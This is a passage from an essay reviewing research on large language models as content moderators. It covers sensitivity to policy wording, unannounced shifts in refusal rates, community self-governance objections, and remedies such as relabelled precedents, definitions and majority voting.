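Moving the policy's exceptions to the front produced an excess of 9.1 percentage points for DeepSeek. The excess was only about 1 point for GPT-5.4 Mini, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed none. The real change of policy altered at least 32% of verdicts, so the results don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that models react to meaningless rewording about as strongly as to a real change.

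### Changes over time

A platform that uses a general model through another company's service can also get different verdicts because that company changed the model. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, looked for such changes in summer 2025. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page, and recorded refusals roughly every two weeks. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation classifier.

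GPT-4.1's refusal rate on a topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate in the abortion category rose from 0% to 20%. OpenAI had announced neither change. Its moderation classifier, by contrast, stayed the same between public updates.

The percentages sound more dramatic than the counts behind them. GPT-5's rise came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". To see whether chance could explain the parallel rise in GPT-4.1, the researchers ran some of the prompts 100 more times each:

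| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 further runs |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker | Not refused | 0 |

The result for "Anti-abortion movements" shows how misleading a single run can be. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase. But they had no set of 100 runs from before the increase, so the repeated runs are better evidence of the model's later behaviour than of a change.

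Refusing to repeat an encyclopedia page is also different from misapplying a platform's rules. Nearly 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, although it repeated hundreds of pages that were longer than one it had refused as too long. The study shows that a chat model's behaviour can shift without notice, but not that a classifier's verdicts drifted. A platform still has reason to keep a fixed set of labelled posts and run them through its classifier regularly. If the verdicts change while the policy stays the same, the cause is probably the model or ordinary randomness, and repeated runs can help to separate the two.

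Older classifiers' outputs also changed over time. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, cites research in which toxicity scores from Perspective API, a widely used moderation service, changed enough between evaluation periods to alter rankings of the models that researchers were comparing.

Language also changes after a model is trained. When *Hatevolution* (2025) swapped newly coined words into sentences, six of 20 models changed their hate speech labels more than 10% of the time.

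### What a prompt leaves out of community moderation

Suppose the volunteers who run a recovery forum must decide whether members may post the weight they have regained. Some members see it as a milestone, and others find any number upsetting. The volunteers argue about a particular post, its author appeals, and the volunteers decide to allow such posts under a warning. Six months later, new members object and the volunteers change the rule. Even a perfectly consistent classifier would have labeled the post without any of this debate.

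In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) object to policy-as-prompt on these grounds. They see moderation as a way for a community to govern itself, and think much of a rule's meaning comes from deliberation, appeals and changing norms. If a model takes over the daily decisions, they argue, volunteers lose the practice through which they learned where the rules fail, and may start rewriting rules to suit the model. They also argue that a language model can't take responsibility for a decision, and that it interprets words based on past usage, which may differ from how the community uses them now.

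They add a technical objection. The company that provides a general model can place its own instructions above the platform's, and these take priority when the two conflict. A community may therefore believe that it has set the rules when it has only added a request to a list that it can't see. (Barreto and colleagues used open models partly to exclude this explanation for their results.)

Defenders of written prompts can reply that human moderators are inconsistent too. Most of Cisco's annotators overlooked a written rule about piracy. Volunteer moderators get tired, know some members better than others, and may never explain a removal. Members can read and dispute written rules, and a forum that publishes its prompt could be more open than one whose moderators decide in a private chat. Members could still debate the hard cases and add the outcomes to the rules.

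This reply is strongest when the forum publishes the text and the model applies it. Neumann and colleagues warn that moderators may keep prompts secret to make evasion harder. Even a public rule is of limited use to someone appealing a decision if the model decided on some other basis. Majumdar and colleagues had models quote the policy text for each verdict, which would at least give an author something specific to challenge. But the models supplied the quotations after deciding, so a relevant quotation doesn't prove that the rule determined the verdict.

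A model's explanation can sound faithful to the rules even when its verdict is wrong. When Chance and Chang gave models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, the models repeated the definitions' vocabulary in their explanations of both verdicts. "Reclamatory" even became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory.

The objection from community governance would remain even if models stopped making these errors, because it depends on whether people keep deciding enough cases to understand and revise their own rules. Neumann and colleagues argue that they won't, but offer no measurements. A forum that sends its disputed posts and appeals to volunteers might lose very little of that understanding, while one that automates everything might find after a year that nobody remembers why a rule exists.

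### Which remedies have evidence behind them

When a model keeps applying a built-in idea of harm instead of the written policy, the best-supported remedies change the precedents it compares content with or the data it is trained on. In the CaseLaw test, relabelling the precedents led the model to apply most of a new policy. CoPE's developers trained their model on contradictory policies, which should discourage it from memorising labels, but they have not published a test of how much this helps on its own. Ordinary further training on the new policy had mixed results in Barreto and colleagues' experiment. Some of the medical results are hard to interpret because the researchers ran out of examples at about 500 of a planned 1,500, and most of those in the permissive set were labelled for removal.

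Adding definitions is the easiest remedy for a model that misses a rule's purpose, but it is unreliable. In Chance and Chang's test, definitions raised F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 and lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. Most of the verdicts that changed were corrections for Gemma 2 but new mistakes for Llama 3. A platform would have to test the definitions on its own model, with enough harmful examples to notice if the model has only become more lenient. Definitions couldn't help Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard in this test because their output didn't vary with the prompt.

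Random variation is easier to reduce, because a platform can run several classifiers and take the majority verdict. If each has an independent one-in-seven chance of giving the minority verdict on a disputed post, a vote of five would give that verdict only about 2% of the time. But one in seven is an average, and voting does nothing for a post on which the classifiers split evenly. Gomez and colleagues warn that disagreement was high enough to matter for such votes. Running five classifiers also costs five times as much as running one, and voting does not correct a mistaken idea of harm that the classifiers share.

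Chance and Chang recommend automating only the categories in which the speaker's identity doesn't matter, and sending the rest to human reviewers. They also want communities to help write the policies. Neumann and colleagues want people to be able to appeal, and models only to assist human decisions. Neither paper tests these arrangements. A trial could assign some forums to full automation and others to a system in which volunteers decide disputed posts, then compare wrongful removals, successful appeals and how often members revise their rules.
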